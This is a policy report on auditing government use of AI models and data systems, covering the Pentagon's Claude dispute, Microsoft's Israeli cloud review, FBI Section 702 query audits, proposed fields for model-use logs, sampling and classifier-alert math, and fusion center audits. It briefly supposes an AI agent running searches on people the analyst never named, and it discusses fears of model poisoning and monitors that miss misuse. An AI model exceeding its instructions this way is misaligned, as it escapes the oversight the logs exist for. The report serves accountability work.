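Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude during the raid as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not establish what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyze satellite images and intelligence. No Americans died in the raid, but Cuba and Venezuela said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel were killed.

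According to a senior administration official, an Anthropic executive then asked an executive at Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the raid had involved the model. The official told Axios that the question implied Anthropic "might disapprove of their software being used", because people had been shot. The Palantir executive also took it as disapproval, according to an account in The Hill cited by Fortune (2026). The Pentagon's Emil Michael said Palantir had told the Pentagon about the question, Fortune (2026) reported in March.

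Anthropic denied this version of events. It said it had not talked to the Pentagon about Claude's use in specific operations, and that its conversations with partners, including Palantir, had not gone beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

Michael said on a podcast that he had wondered "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). He took the worry to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the department's leaders realized how much they depended on one supplier.

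The public evidence doesn't settle what the executive meant. The U.S. District Court noted that the government's records did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the operation's legality or morality, or something else. A supplier could reasonably ask about any of these. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use.

Michael's memo described the use as "clearly permitted" under the terms Anthropic had agreed with the contractor. The Pentagon therefore wasn't accusing Anthropic of blocking anything, nor was Anthropic alleging a breach. Yet the memo listed the questioning among its reasons for treating the company as a security risk, which gives other suppliers good reason to keep quiet if they have doubts about an operation.

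The episode also shows that a company may not be able to rely on a platform partner for information. Palantir does a lot of business with the Pentagon, so it has more to lose by upsetting the department than by leaving Anthropic uninformed. In February a source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. Anthropic could not see the prompts or the risk scores, so its confidence must have rested largely on what its partners and the Pentagon told it.

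A contract could make such questions routine. It could name an official who must tell the company, within 30 days, whether a particular use fell within the agreed terms, and it could forbid the department from holding the question against the company. A yes or no would reveal very little about the operation, but the company would still have to trust the answer.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

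A company that runs the servers has more power, but it may still not know what its customer is doing. Microsoft discovered this in 2025 with Israel's Defense Ministry, which bought its cloud storage and AI services.

After employees and news reports raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft reviewed its work with Israel's Ministry of Defense and hired an outside firm to help. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. It added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

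On August 6, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this. Nine days later, the company announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy.

In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the story. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers used only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open anything the ministry had stored. The records showed that the ministry was using AI services and how much Azure storage it was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled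 certain subscriptions, including some for storage and AI, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

Business records can therefore reveal a breach without anyone reading the customer's files. A company hosting a frontier model could likewise notice that an account meant for drafting memos had processed ten million documents overnight. But Microsoft presumably had similar records in May and found nothing wrong. It didn't know where to look until The Guardian's reporting. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Reporters are much less likely to find a source when an intelligence agency uses a model on a classified network.

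The data may also have been gone by the time Microsoft acted. The Guardian, in a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said the unit, known as Unit 8200, appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first story. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. JNS repeats the claim but credits The Guardian, so it isn't independent confirmation. The Israeli military and Amazon did not respond to The Guardian's request for comment. If the report is right, Microsoft made the surveillance less convenient but did not end it.

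Microsoft had more control when Israel needed its permission. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Microsoft approved some of the government's requests for emergency help in finding hostages and refused others. A company couldn't review millions of ordinary prompts this way, but it might be able to review a few unusual jobs, such as running a model over a bulk data set about its own country's citizens.

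### Company employees inside the agency

OpenAI's plan to station cleared staff with the military has a precedent. Two decades ago, phone company employees worked in FBI offices, and the Justice Department's inspector general investigated the arrangement.

After the September 11 attacks, the FBI wanted telephone records faster. It signed contracts with three phone companies, which the inspector general calls Company A, Company B and Company C, to put their employees in its Communications Analysis Unit. Company A filled two positions there and the others one each. The employees could search their own companies' databases from their desks. One or more of the companies had staff there from April 2003 to January 2008.

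Except in an emergency, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act required the FBI to use legal process. One example was a national security letter, a written demand that a senior FBI official had to sign.

The unit often used "exigent letters" instead. In most of them, it claimed that there was an emergency and that the FBI had already asked prosecutors for a subpoena. Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, told Congress that the unit had issued at least 722 of these letters between March 2003 and November 2006, seeking records on more than 2,000 phone numbers. Many were sent when there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena.

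Agents also made requests by email, by phone, in person and on Post-it notes, covering at least 3,500 more numbers. Company employees would check their databases and describe what they found, or let agents look at the screen. The unit called these checks "sneak peeks". One senior FBI official said it was "like having the ATM in your living room". Fine's investigators couldn't establish how many informal requests agents had made because the FBI kept such poor records.

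The exigent letters were not proper paperwork, and employees of all three companies, who were best placed to insist on it, sometimes wrote the letters themselves and gave them to FBI staff to sign and return.

The 2010 report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General describes how this came to seem normal. The companies' employees shared an open office with FBI staff, had FBI email accounts, attended unit meetings and went to happy hours. One kept an email folder called "TEAM USA". Each side assumed the other had checked the law. The FBI supervisor who signed the first exigent letter, in New York in 2002, understood that Company A's lawyers had approved the idea and never thought about the legal authority for it. Until late 2006, the only FBI lawyers to review the three contracts were procurement specialists.

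The arrangement did help investigators, who had previously received some records on paper and had to retype them. The inspector general thought the friendly relations would have been unremarkable with proper training and supervision. After an earlier report exposed the exigent letters in March 2007, the FBI banned them, trained its staff and moved the companies' employees out of its offices. It eventually purged records for nearly 20% of the phone numbers in the letters and in the blanket demands it later issued to cover them.

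OpenAI's staff may do better than the phone companies' employees, who were there to supply records, because OpenAI says some of its people are there for safety. But the phone companies could cite a federal statute when they wanted to refuse, while OpenAI's researchers would have to rely on a contract with several disputed words. The investigation covered only a few companies at one agency, so it doesn't prove that embedded employees always give in, but it is good evidence that their presence can make misuse easier. OpenAI would have a better safeguard if the people looking for misuse did not also help analysts, worked in a separate office, and reported to someone with no stake in the contract's renewal.

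The companies' files were more useful than their employees. Fine's office subpoenaed the three companies for copies of the letters and used them to count how many the FBI had sent. If the FBI had held the only copies, the investigators might never have arrived at the total of 722. An agency's model logs also need a second copy, stored where the agency can't edit or lose it.

### The supplier as a security risk

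The Pentagon sees a supplier's power to watch or stop its work as a danger in itself. In his March 2 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. On the podcast, he said a rogue developer could also "poison the model" so that it gave false answers or ignored instructions.

The objection to letting a company see and block military requests is serious. Prompts from a military planning office could reveal a raid before it happened, so foreign spies would try very hard to get into any company that received them. A classifier error that would be a nuisance in an office could also get someone killed in battle, where soldiers can't pause to appeal to the company.

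The objection didn't fit Claude Gov well, because Anthropic couldn't see the prompts or switch the model off. In a declaration of March 17, Michael still warned of a shut-off during an operation. A second declaration a week later covered only the risk from new versions, and government lawyers eventually described the threat as "model poisoning". The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and was left arguing that it could not trust the company. The courts have disagreed about whether that was enough, and a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation in September, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) report.

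By the same reasoning, the Pentagon should worry more about OpenAI than about Anthropic. If OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers on a classified cloud, it can interrupt military work in a way that Anthropic could not. Yet the Pentagon signed the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may have less control than its announcement suggests, or the Pentagon may tolerate a trusted supplier that can block requests, provided there are alternatives.

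Michael's preferred remedy was to have alternatives. "I need redundancy," he said, explaining that he wanted every company's models on the same terms. This sensibly protects against a shut-off, because the military can switch to another model if one fails, but it also weakens every supplier's limits on how its models are used.

### Letting a cleared third party watch

Most of the Pentagon's fears are that an operation will be interrupted or that secrets will reach a company's offices. Oversight doesn't always require either. A reviewer with a security clearance could read the logs inside the classified network a week after an operation, with no power to block anything. The company would learn only whether the reviewer had found a breach and, if so, which contract term was breached.

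No detailed plan for such a reviewer appears to be public. The nearest thing is a working group that OpenAI says the Pentagon plans to convene, with leaders from AI companies, cloud providers and the department. OpenAI expects the group to be a forum for "ongoing dialogue" on capabilities, privacy and national security, but has not said that the group will see any logs.

Claude Gov's monitor already scores prompts. A reviewer could start with the highest-scoring prompts, then check a random sample of the rest for kinds of misuse that the monitor misses and so scores low.

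Choosing the reviewer would be harder. Cloud providers have the staff and the clearances, but they want the Pentagon's business. A law firm working for the AI company would have a reason to favor its client, and the Pentagon might not give it access. An independent research organization might be acceptable to both sides if neither could fire it on its own or cut its budget after an unwelcome finding. It would also need permission to take disputed cases to an inspector general or Congress, since otherwise the Pentagon could simply reject its conclusions.

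A later review can't undo a strike or an arrest, so for a few uses with severe consequences, the parties could keep an automatic block that a commander can override at once. The reviewer would receive each override the next day. Adding reviewers would create some risk of leaks, but a dozen more cleared people is a small addition to a network that thousands already use.

Devices in the field would need a separate rule. A drone that has lost its connection can't send its logs, so the contract would have to require that the drone store them and that the unit hand them over when the drone returns. The logs would probably be lost if the drone were destroyed.

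## Usage logs and audits inside the agency

When a company can't see how an agency uses its model, the agency's own log may hold the only evidence of a breach. No auditor appears to have published a review of such logs from a military or intelligence agency. The closest well-documented case is the FBI's searches of messages collected under Section 702, a surveillance law that has expired but under which collection continues for now. Justice Department lawyers and the surveillance court have checked those searches for years, and the government has released much of what they found.

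### What the FBI must record

*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ OIG, 2025), which Congress ordered from the Justice Department's inspector general, explains the standard for an FBI search, or query. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence and have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some. The search must also be narrow enough to avoid returning unrelated material.

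This standard is more precise than a ban on "mass surveillance", because an auditor can apply it to one search at a time. But the FBI and the lawyers checking its work disagreed for years about how high a search's chance of success had to be. In 2021 the surveillance court called the bureau's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient".

When the search term identifies a US person, the FBI must keep the term, the date, the searcher's identity and a written statement of the facts justifying the search. Its systems also prompt employees to enter who approved the search and when. Searches for foreigners need no written reason, so an employee may not remember the reason when auditors ask months later. Since June 2023, one mid-sized field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every search. Its staff told the inspector general that the work was manageable and that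 agents liked having the "top cover".

The main auditor is the Justice Department's National Security Division, which is independent of the FBI. The FBI sends the division logs of searches every week, and the division reports the breaches it finds to the court and Congress. Its lawyers can't log in to the FBI's systems, so they depend on the bureau for a complete log. An April 2024 law required the department to audit, within 180 days, every search labeled as a US-person search. That requirement was due to end by April 20, 2026, but the FBI has said it will keep working with the division to review all such searches. The division reads samples of the searches labeled as foreign. It planned to visit four large field offices every other year and the rest every three or four years.

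Other FBI work is checked much less. The bureau can open an "assessment", its lowest level of inquiry, without evidence of a crime. GAO (2026) found that the FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches of the assessment rules, although the bureau thinks this undercounts the breaches. The Justice Department audits a sample of national security assessments at each field office about every four years.

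### Search counts and error rates

The division's audits found no significant problems in the first years after Congress created Section 702 in 2008. From about 2016 they found many, often in "batch jobs", which let an employee run a long list of search terms under a single justification. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. At the time, the FBI, unlike the NSA and CIA, did not require staff to write down why they were searching for an American.

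The FBI added a justification step in 2019, but employees could choose a reason from a menu. Serious breaches continued in 2020 and 2021, when staff ran searches on people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, people suspected of taking part in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and members of Congress. One set of batch jobs covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. None of these searches had the specific factual basis the standard requires.

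The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's transparency report (ODNI 2026) extends the yearly counts to November 2025. The table combines its figures with those in the inspector general's report.

| Year to November | FBI searches for US persons | Reviewed searches that failed the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | No comparable figure |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | About 9.4% |
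| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | No comparable figure |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 0.7% (April 2024 to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No comparable figure |

Most of the rise in 2021 came from one investigation into foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure. These counts leave out repeats of the same search term. The government first put the 2021 figure at up to 3.4 million, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. The 2025 figure rose 34%, though ODNI says it "slightly increased".

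The error rates depend on who checks. The FBI's own audit office sampled 2,159 searches from April 2020 to March 2021, including searches of other foreign intelligence wiretaps, and found that 18% failed the standard. In its next sample, which ended in March 2022, 4% failed. ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives the newest published figure, a compliance rate of 98.9%, which means about one in 90 reviewed searches broke a rule.

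### Which changes reduced the errors

The FBI made so many changes within a few years that the inspector general did not try to measure the effect of each one. The timing and type of the remaining errors still give some indication of those effects.

Changing a default setting had the clearest effect. Until mid-2021, a search in the FBI's main systems included Section 702 data unless the employee opted out. The bureau chose this default so that employees would not miss a threat, but many searched the data without knowing it. In June and August 2021 the FBI reversed the default. The number of searches of Section 702 data fell immediately, and the surveillance court called the new setting the "only apparent explanation". The inspector general concluded that the change eliminated most of the accidental breaches.

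From June 2021, a lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches, and since September 2023 a lawyer has had to approve every batch. Between 2019 and 2021, batch jobs produced tens of thousands of improper searches. Since September 2023, the division has found only two that failed the legal standard. But staff also mostly stopped using the tool, and the number of approved batches fell from 51 in spring 2022 to one in spring 2024. The approval rule may have reduced improper searches as much by discouraging batches as by improving them.

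The evidence on written justifications is weaker. In fall 2021 the FBI replaced the menu with a box where staff had to explain the facts in their own words. The failure rate then fell from 9.4% to 3.1%, but the new default and new training came at around the same time. Some employees found ways to read results without writing anything, so in September 2023 the FBI required staff to write the justification before the search would run. The inspector general thought the requirement probably helped because it made people think about the standard first.

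The FBI's auditors have since built a "Query Assistant" that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk. Its developers were exploring machine learning to help staff write their justifications. That could defeat the purpose of the written justification, because a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any search, and the employee could paste it in without thinking about the facts.

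Since April 2024 a lawyer must also approve every search for a US person, except in emergencies. This appears to work, judging by the errors that remain. Among 9,089 such searches in the following year, the division found 127 that broke a rule, including 68 that failed the legal standard itself. Thirty-seven of the 68 were typing mistakes, 13 left out a filter (such as a limit to one type of case), and only 18 lacked enough facts to justify the search. PCLOB, the federal privacy board, also credits the approval requirements with reducing breaches.

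The FBI's deputy director must approve searches on politicians, journalists and similar people. Paul Abbate, who held the job until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had refused several. The FBI could not give details because it keeps no record of refused requests. The inspector general recommended keeping one and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. That objection is hard to accept, because a list of refusals is the best evidence that an approver ever refuses a request.

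Discipline has been light. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI reviewed more than 800 matters under its new penalty rules and found negligence in six. One of the six employees had labeled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a justification for seeing the results.

These checks may also have discouraged useful searches. FBI employees described colleagues who feared "FISA jail" or thought a search wasn't worth the paperwork, and several officials worried about missing a threat. Nobody has studied how many of the abandoned searches were worthwhile, and none of the interviewed employees who run searches said they were reluctant themselves. Just Security argues that if the FBI now runs only a few thousand searches a year, judges could approve them and the bureau would need fewer layers of internal review.

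### What the 2025 review could not establish

The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be running improper searches on a wide scale. But the review covered only one year, and the inspector general relied on the National Security Division's decisions about which searches were improper instead of judging each one independently.

They also found that the FBI's audit office was badly short of staff. The unit that audits national security work had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told the office that it would be moved into another division and lose its senior post. The head of the office resigned the next month.

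The most serious gap was in the log itself. The FBI's main search system had a filter that let an employee call up a foreign target's messages, choose from a list of people who had written to that target, and read only their messages. Choosing an American had much the same effect as searching for that American by name. But the system's designers had not treated the filter as a search, so the system required no approval or justification for using it and did not record when it was used.

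The National Security Division learned of the filter around August 2024. Its lawyers sometimes watch FBI staff work during office visits and have found troublesome features this way before. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, then restored it later that year with logging and the usual prompts. The division thought most of the earlier uses would probably have met the legal standard, since each narrowed an existing search, but it couldn't check without a record. Just Security points out that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown. The low error rates cover only the searches the FBI logged.

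The problem seems to be wider than one filter. On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court renewed the program but objected to tools agencies had built to sort messages, according to a New York Times report quoted by The American Prospect (2026). The court reportedly held that narrowing results to an American's messages turns a search for a foreigner into a search for an American. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) says the court ordered agencies to rebuild the tools, though Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed the details. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, cites press reports that the FBI had been using a second filter and the NSA and CIA had similar ones. The court's opinion is still secret, and EPIC sued on November 24 to obtain it.

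An analyst might ask a model to pick out the discontented people in a foreign target's mailbox. If press reports of the ruling describe the court's reasoning accurately, the agency should log that prompt as a search for every American the model names.

### What a model's log should hold

A database search is simple enough for the FBI to log in a few fields, but a log of model use needs more because the model itself may select which files to open.

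| Field | What to keep | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person's own account, and whoever approved the work | Whether this person had the training and authority |
| Stated purpose | The reason in the user's own words, written before the model runs | Whether the reason fits the prompt |
| Prompt | The full request, attached files and any standing instructions from the agency | Whether the user asked for something forbidden |
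| Data reached | Every database and record the model opened | Whether it read Americans' messages or purchased location data |
| Tools called | Each search or program the model ran, with the exact terms | Whether the model went beyond the request |
| Output | The complete answer, including refusals, before anyone edits it | Whether the answer profiles a person |
| Recipient | Every person, agency or program that received the answer | Whether the output left the agency |

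An analyst could request profiles of people at a protest with a prompt that looks harmless, such as "summarize the attached file". An auditor would need the "data reached" field to see that the file held phone locations and the "output" field to see that the summary named the organizers. The agency has to save the answer when the model generates it, because the same prompt can produce a different answer later.

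The log should also come from two sources. The software that runs the model can record prompts and answers, and each database can separately record the data it releases. An auditor can then compare the two and look for data that left a database with no matching prompt, a sign that someone is using an unlogged tool. The FBI's filter might have been discovered sooner if its database had recorded every message it displayed.

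A log this complete is itself dangerous because it would hold every profile an analyst ever asked for, including the improper ones, and a curious employee could search it. Only auditors and investigators should have access, and the agency should delete old entries on a fixed schedule that leaves time for the audit. With the FBI's 180-day deadline, entries kept for only 90 days could be deleted before anyone read them.

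### Counting an agent's searches

When a model works as an agent, one instruction can lead to hundreds of searches, so it is hard to know whether a breach rate means breaches per instruction or per search.

Suppose an analyst tells an AI agent to find out who organized a protest. The agent collects 150 names and looks up each one in three databases, so one instruction leads to 450 searches using 150 different terms. Suppose the same office gave 999 other instructions that year, each leading to a single lawful search for a different term. If the protest work was improper, the office's breach rate is 0.1% counted by instruction, 13% by search term and 31% by search, and an agency that wanted to look good could truthfully publish the first figure.

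The FBI already has a version of this problem with batch jobs. ODNI explains that the FBI counts every search in a batch separately, and if any of them concerns a US person, it counts them all as US-person searches. This rule is sensible because it errs toward more protection. But the FBI counts a repeated term only once, however many times staff search for it. In the year to November 2025, approved batch jobs contained 3,486 searches. The division counted only 15 approved jobs in the first half of that period. If the second half was similar, each job averaged more than 100 searches.

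An AI agent's searches are harder to justify than a batch submitted by a person. A person who submits a batch to the FBI's system has chosen the search terms, but an AI agent may pick a name from one document and search for it in another before any human has seen it. The analyst then can't have had specific facts about the person named. Justifying only the original instruction in writing would repeat the mistake that caused the FBI's worst breaches, in which one justification covered thousands of people.

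An agency could require the agent to get approval before searching for an American whom the analyst did not name. This would slow some urgent work, so the rule would need an emergency exception with a review afterward. Every search should also carry the ID number of the instruction that led to it, even if the agent passed part of the job to other agents. The agency could then publish separate counts of instructions, searches and people.

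### How many records to read

Auditors cannot read every prompt on a system as busy as GenAI.mil, but they can draw a random sample or use a classifier to pick out suspicious entries.

Let p be the share of records that contain a breach. The chance that n randomly chosen records are all clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one record in 1,000 contains a breach, an auditor needs to read about 3,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding one. The number needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the breach rate, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 records.

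Many real samples are too small to reliably detect rare breaches. In 2024 the National Security Division drew a random sample of 498 FBI searches labeled as foreign and found four breaches. The sample was large enough to detect a problem affecting nearly 1% of searches, but if the breach rate had been 1 in 1,000, it would have had only a 39% chance of including one.

A log can also contain many breaches even if a sample of it contains none. An auditor who reads 3,000 records and finds no breach can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but a million prompts at just under that rate would still include nearly 1,000 breaches. This estimate assumes that auditors recognize every breach they read. If they miss half, they need to read about 6,000 records for the same confidence. It also assumes that they sample the whole log. One FBI employee working from outdated guidance was responsible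 for 37 of the 66 American searches that the division found mislabeled as foreign. Auditors who visited only other offices would have missed all 37.

A classifier can check every record, but it produces false alarms. If a million prompts include 100 breaches, a classifier that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts will flag 90 breaches and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. The auditor will get about 10,100 alerts, of which about one in 112 is real.

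At five minutes per record, reviewing the alerts would take one person about five months of full-time work, compared with 40 years for the full million records. But someone who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row may dismiss a real one too. Reducing false alarms therefore helps more than catching a few extra breaches. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless prompts, about one alert in 12 would be real.

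An agency shouldn't suspend or discipline anyone because of an alert alone, since the person flagged is almost certainly innocent. Auditors shouldn't rely on alerts alone either, because the classifier in this example misses ten breaches among about 990,000 unflagged prompts. They would have to check a random sample of more than 250,000 unflagged prompts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach.

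A random sample estimates how common breaches are and can show whether the classifier is missing a common kind, while the classifier finds individual cases to investigate. For the most sensitive uses, such as running a model over bulk data about Americans or asking it about a journalist, people should review every record. The FBI's experience suggests that this is practical if approval rules keep the number of such uses in the thousands, but it was not practical in 2021, when there were nearly three million.

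### Police reports without a first draft

Local police departments have used language models with much less record-keeping. In 2024 Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, began selling a tool called Draft One. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses an OpenAI model to draft the police report. The officer fills in the gaps, edits the text and signs the report.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep the first draft once the officer had copied the text into the department's records system and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said this was by design, because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

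If a police report says that a suspect reached for his waistband and the video doesn't show it, a defense lawyer will want to know whether that detail came from the officer's memory or from an error by the model. If the model's draft wasn't kept, an officer can blame the software and nobody can check. The department also can't tell whether its officers correct the model's mistakes or sign whatever it writes. The body camera recording usually survives and is better evidence of what happened than any draft, but it can't show which words in the report came from the model.

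California's SB 524, in force since January 1, 2026, requires police departments to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the final version. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the department must record who used the tool and which recordings the tool drew on. These requirements cover several fields of the log described above, including the user, the data and the unedited output. A law Utah passed in 2025 requires disclosure and an officer's certification of accuracy, but it does not require departments to keep drafts.

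California's law doesn't apply to federal agencies. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, described body camera footage of an immigration agent using ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report. The agent gave the chatbot a brief description and several images.

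## What audits of fusion centers found

A good log is harder to keep when several agencies share one system, because each has its own rules and superiors. Fusion centers, where police and federal agencies pool information, have worked this way for about two decades, and auditors have examined them repeatedly.

### Who works there, who pays and whose rules apply

States and large cities set up most of the centers after the September 11 attacks, and there are now about 80. Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes them as state-run collaborations that share information with each other, the federal government and often private companies. A state or city usually owns the center and hires its director. DHS contributes grants, security clearances, access to federal networks and some of its intelligence officers.

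Suppose a county deputy reports a man photographing a dam. An analyst at the fusion center looks up the man's name in state and federal databases and decides whether the report is worth keeping. If it is, the analyst can file it as a suspicious activity report, which other centers and the FBI can search. A DHS officer at the center may also report it to DHS headquarters. Within a day, three or four agencies could have a copy.

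| Person at the center | Main rules on information about Americans | Who can discipline them |
|---|---|---|
| State police analyst | State law and the center's privacy policy | The state police |
| City detective | City policy and the center's privacy policy | The city police department |
| DHS intelligence officer | DHS guidelines under Executive Order 12333 | DHS |
| FBI agent | The attorney general's guidelines for the FBI | The FBI |

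The director runs the office but usually can't discipline most of the people in it.

### What the federal regulation requires

The main federal limit on what a fusion center may keep is 28 CFR Part 23, *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* (2009), a Justice Department regulation on shared databases of criminal intelligence. A center may keep intelligence on a person only if there is "reasonable suspicion" that the person is involved in crime, meaning enough facts for a trained officer to see a "reasonable possibility" of involvement in a definable criminal activity. The center can't keep information on anyone's political or religious views unless it directly relates to such a crime. It must record who receives information, when and why, and review each entry within five years.

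These rules are good, but the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *A Guide to Criminal Intelligence Policies* (2015) explains that on their own they apply only to systems supported by one federal crime-control law. DHS grants come under other laws, so DHS extends the regulation to fusion centers through its grant conditions. DHS also requires each center to adopt a written privacy policy, and nearly every center had one by 2011.

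The regulation also excludes analysis and work products that nobody retains, stores or exchanges, according to the *1993 Revision and Commentary* (1993) from NCIRC, a resource center for police intelligence units. An analyst who asks a language model for a profile, reads the answer and closes the window may therefore be outside the regulation, while one who emails the answer to a colleague probably isn't. Officials also don't treat suspicious activity reports as criminal intelligence. The behavior in those reports only has to be "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or another crime, a standard that a federal appeals court upheld in 2019. The name of the man at the dam could therefore stay in the database of suspicious activity reports, even though he probably wouldn't qualify for the intelligence database.

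Enforcement is the weakest part of 28 CFR Part 23. The operator of a shared database must establish reasonable suspicion for each entry, but it can delegate this to the agency that submits the entry, subject to "routine inspection and audit". NCIRC's *System Data Fields to Assist in Complying With 28 CFR Part 23* recommends asking the submitting agency to affirm on each record that the record meets the requirements. The supporting facts stay in that agency's files, so if nobody inspects them, the affirmation is the only check. The regulation doesn't specify how often inspections must happen, and it leaves each operator to write its own sanctions for misuse.

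One senior official must certify in writing that they take "full responsibility" for the system, but that official depends on affirmations from agencies they don't run.

The text of *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* has hardly changed since 1993. CustomsMobile's copy, checked in June 2026, has the same sections and a 1993 source note.

### The Senate inquiry of 2012

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations investigated fusion centers for two years and published its findings on October 3, 2012. Unlike most auditors of intelligence work, it read the centers' output, including drafts that DHS had decided not to release.

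Investigators reviewed 610 draft intelligence reports that DHS officers at the centers had filed between April 1, 2009 and April 30, 2010. DHS never published 188 of them, nearly a third. Its reviewers found that many contained nothing useful or were unrelated to the department's work. They stopped about 40 because the drafts might have violated rules protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. One draft concerned a leaflet in which a motorcycle club advised its members on how to behave when the police stopped them, and a reviewer pointed out that nothing in the leaflet was illegal.

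DHS published 386 unclassified reports from the period, and only 94 of them had any connection to terrorism, the centers' original purpose. Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel’s criticisms* (2012) reported that the Senate subcommittee called the intelligence "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely" and sometimes a danger to civil liberties.

The 188 cancelled drafts show that officers in the field were writing things they shouldn't have, and that reviewers in Washington were stopping those drafts from circulating. DHS had introduced that review in 2009. It delayed reports by months, which is a serious problem for warnings about terrorism. DHS also kept many of the cancelled drafts, so its files could still contain names that its own reviewers had considered improper to circulate.

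DHS gave the officers about a week of training before sending them out to report on Americans, and it didn't evaluate them on the quality of their reports. Officers who repeatedly filed useless or possibly illegal drafts faced no sanction.

The subcommittee couldn't establish how much DHS had spent on fusion centers. DHS estimated the total since 2003 at between $289 million and $1.4 billion. The range was so wide because DHS gave the money to states in broader grants and didn't reliably track how much reached the centers. The San Diego center spent about $75,000 on 55 flat-screen televisions for "open-source monitoring," which officials told investigators meant watching the news.

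In November 2011, Illinois's fusion center reported that hackers in Russia had broken into a water utility's control system and destroyed a pump. The pump had broken, and the log did show a connection from Russia, but it came from a utility contractor who had logged in while traveling there. Analysts wrongly linked the two events without calling the contractor, whose username was in the log. DHS circulated the claim to the intelligence community before anyone corrected it. A report written by a language model could easily contain the same mistake, worded just as confidently.

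### The replies

DHS called the Senate report "out-of-date and misleading" and said it had already fixed many of the problems. It also accused investigators of refusing to look at relevant data, including classified material. The Independent's *Homeland Security, law enforcement officials speak up for 'fusion centres'* reports a subcommittee official's reply that investigators had read redacted versions of classified reports and had not refused any relevant document. Senator Tom Coburn, who led the investigation, accused DHS of hindering it.

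Joe Lieberman, chairman of the full committee and one of the centers' main backers in Congress, accepted that some centers might have misused grants but rejected the report's main conclusion. He said the centers had generated hundreds of tips and leads for current FBI investigations. He complained that the investigators hadn't reviewed the finished intelligence that officials in Washington wrote from the centers' raw reports. Peter King, who chaired the corresponding House committee, said the report painted "with too broad a brush".

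Eight police, state and intelligence associations argued that the investigators had misunderstood the centers' purpose, since many deal with all kinds of crime. Thomas O'Reilly, a former Justice Department official who had run the national program for suspicious activity reports, compared them to Interstate 95, which the federal government built from Maine to Florida knowing that local people would use it for short trips.

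The defenders were right that the 610 drafts, which came from DHS officers, are little evidence of what state analysts did for local police. A center that gave the federal government nothing useful could still have helped its own state. That doesn't answer the findings on privacy or money. As evidence of progress, O'Reilly said the centers had helped produce about 25,000 vetted suspicious activity reports and train some 250,000 officers, Government Executive reported. Those figures don't show how many of the reports were useful or how many should never have been written.

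### Later federal audits

In a November 2011 report, the DHS inspector general mainly examined how well the department supported fusion centers. The report found that this support had increased but that DHS had not finished a department-wide strategy. The inspector general can examine the department's staff, networks and grants, but mostly cannot examine files that belong to state police forces.

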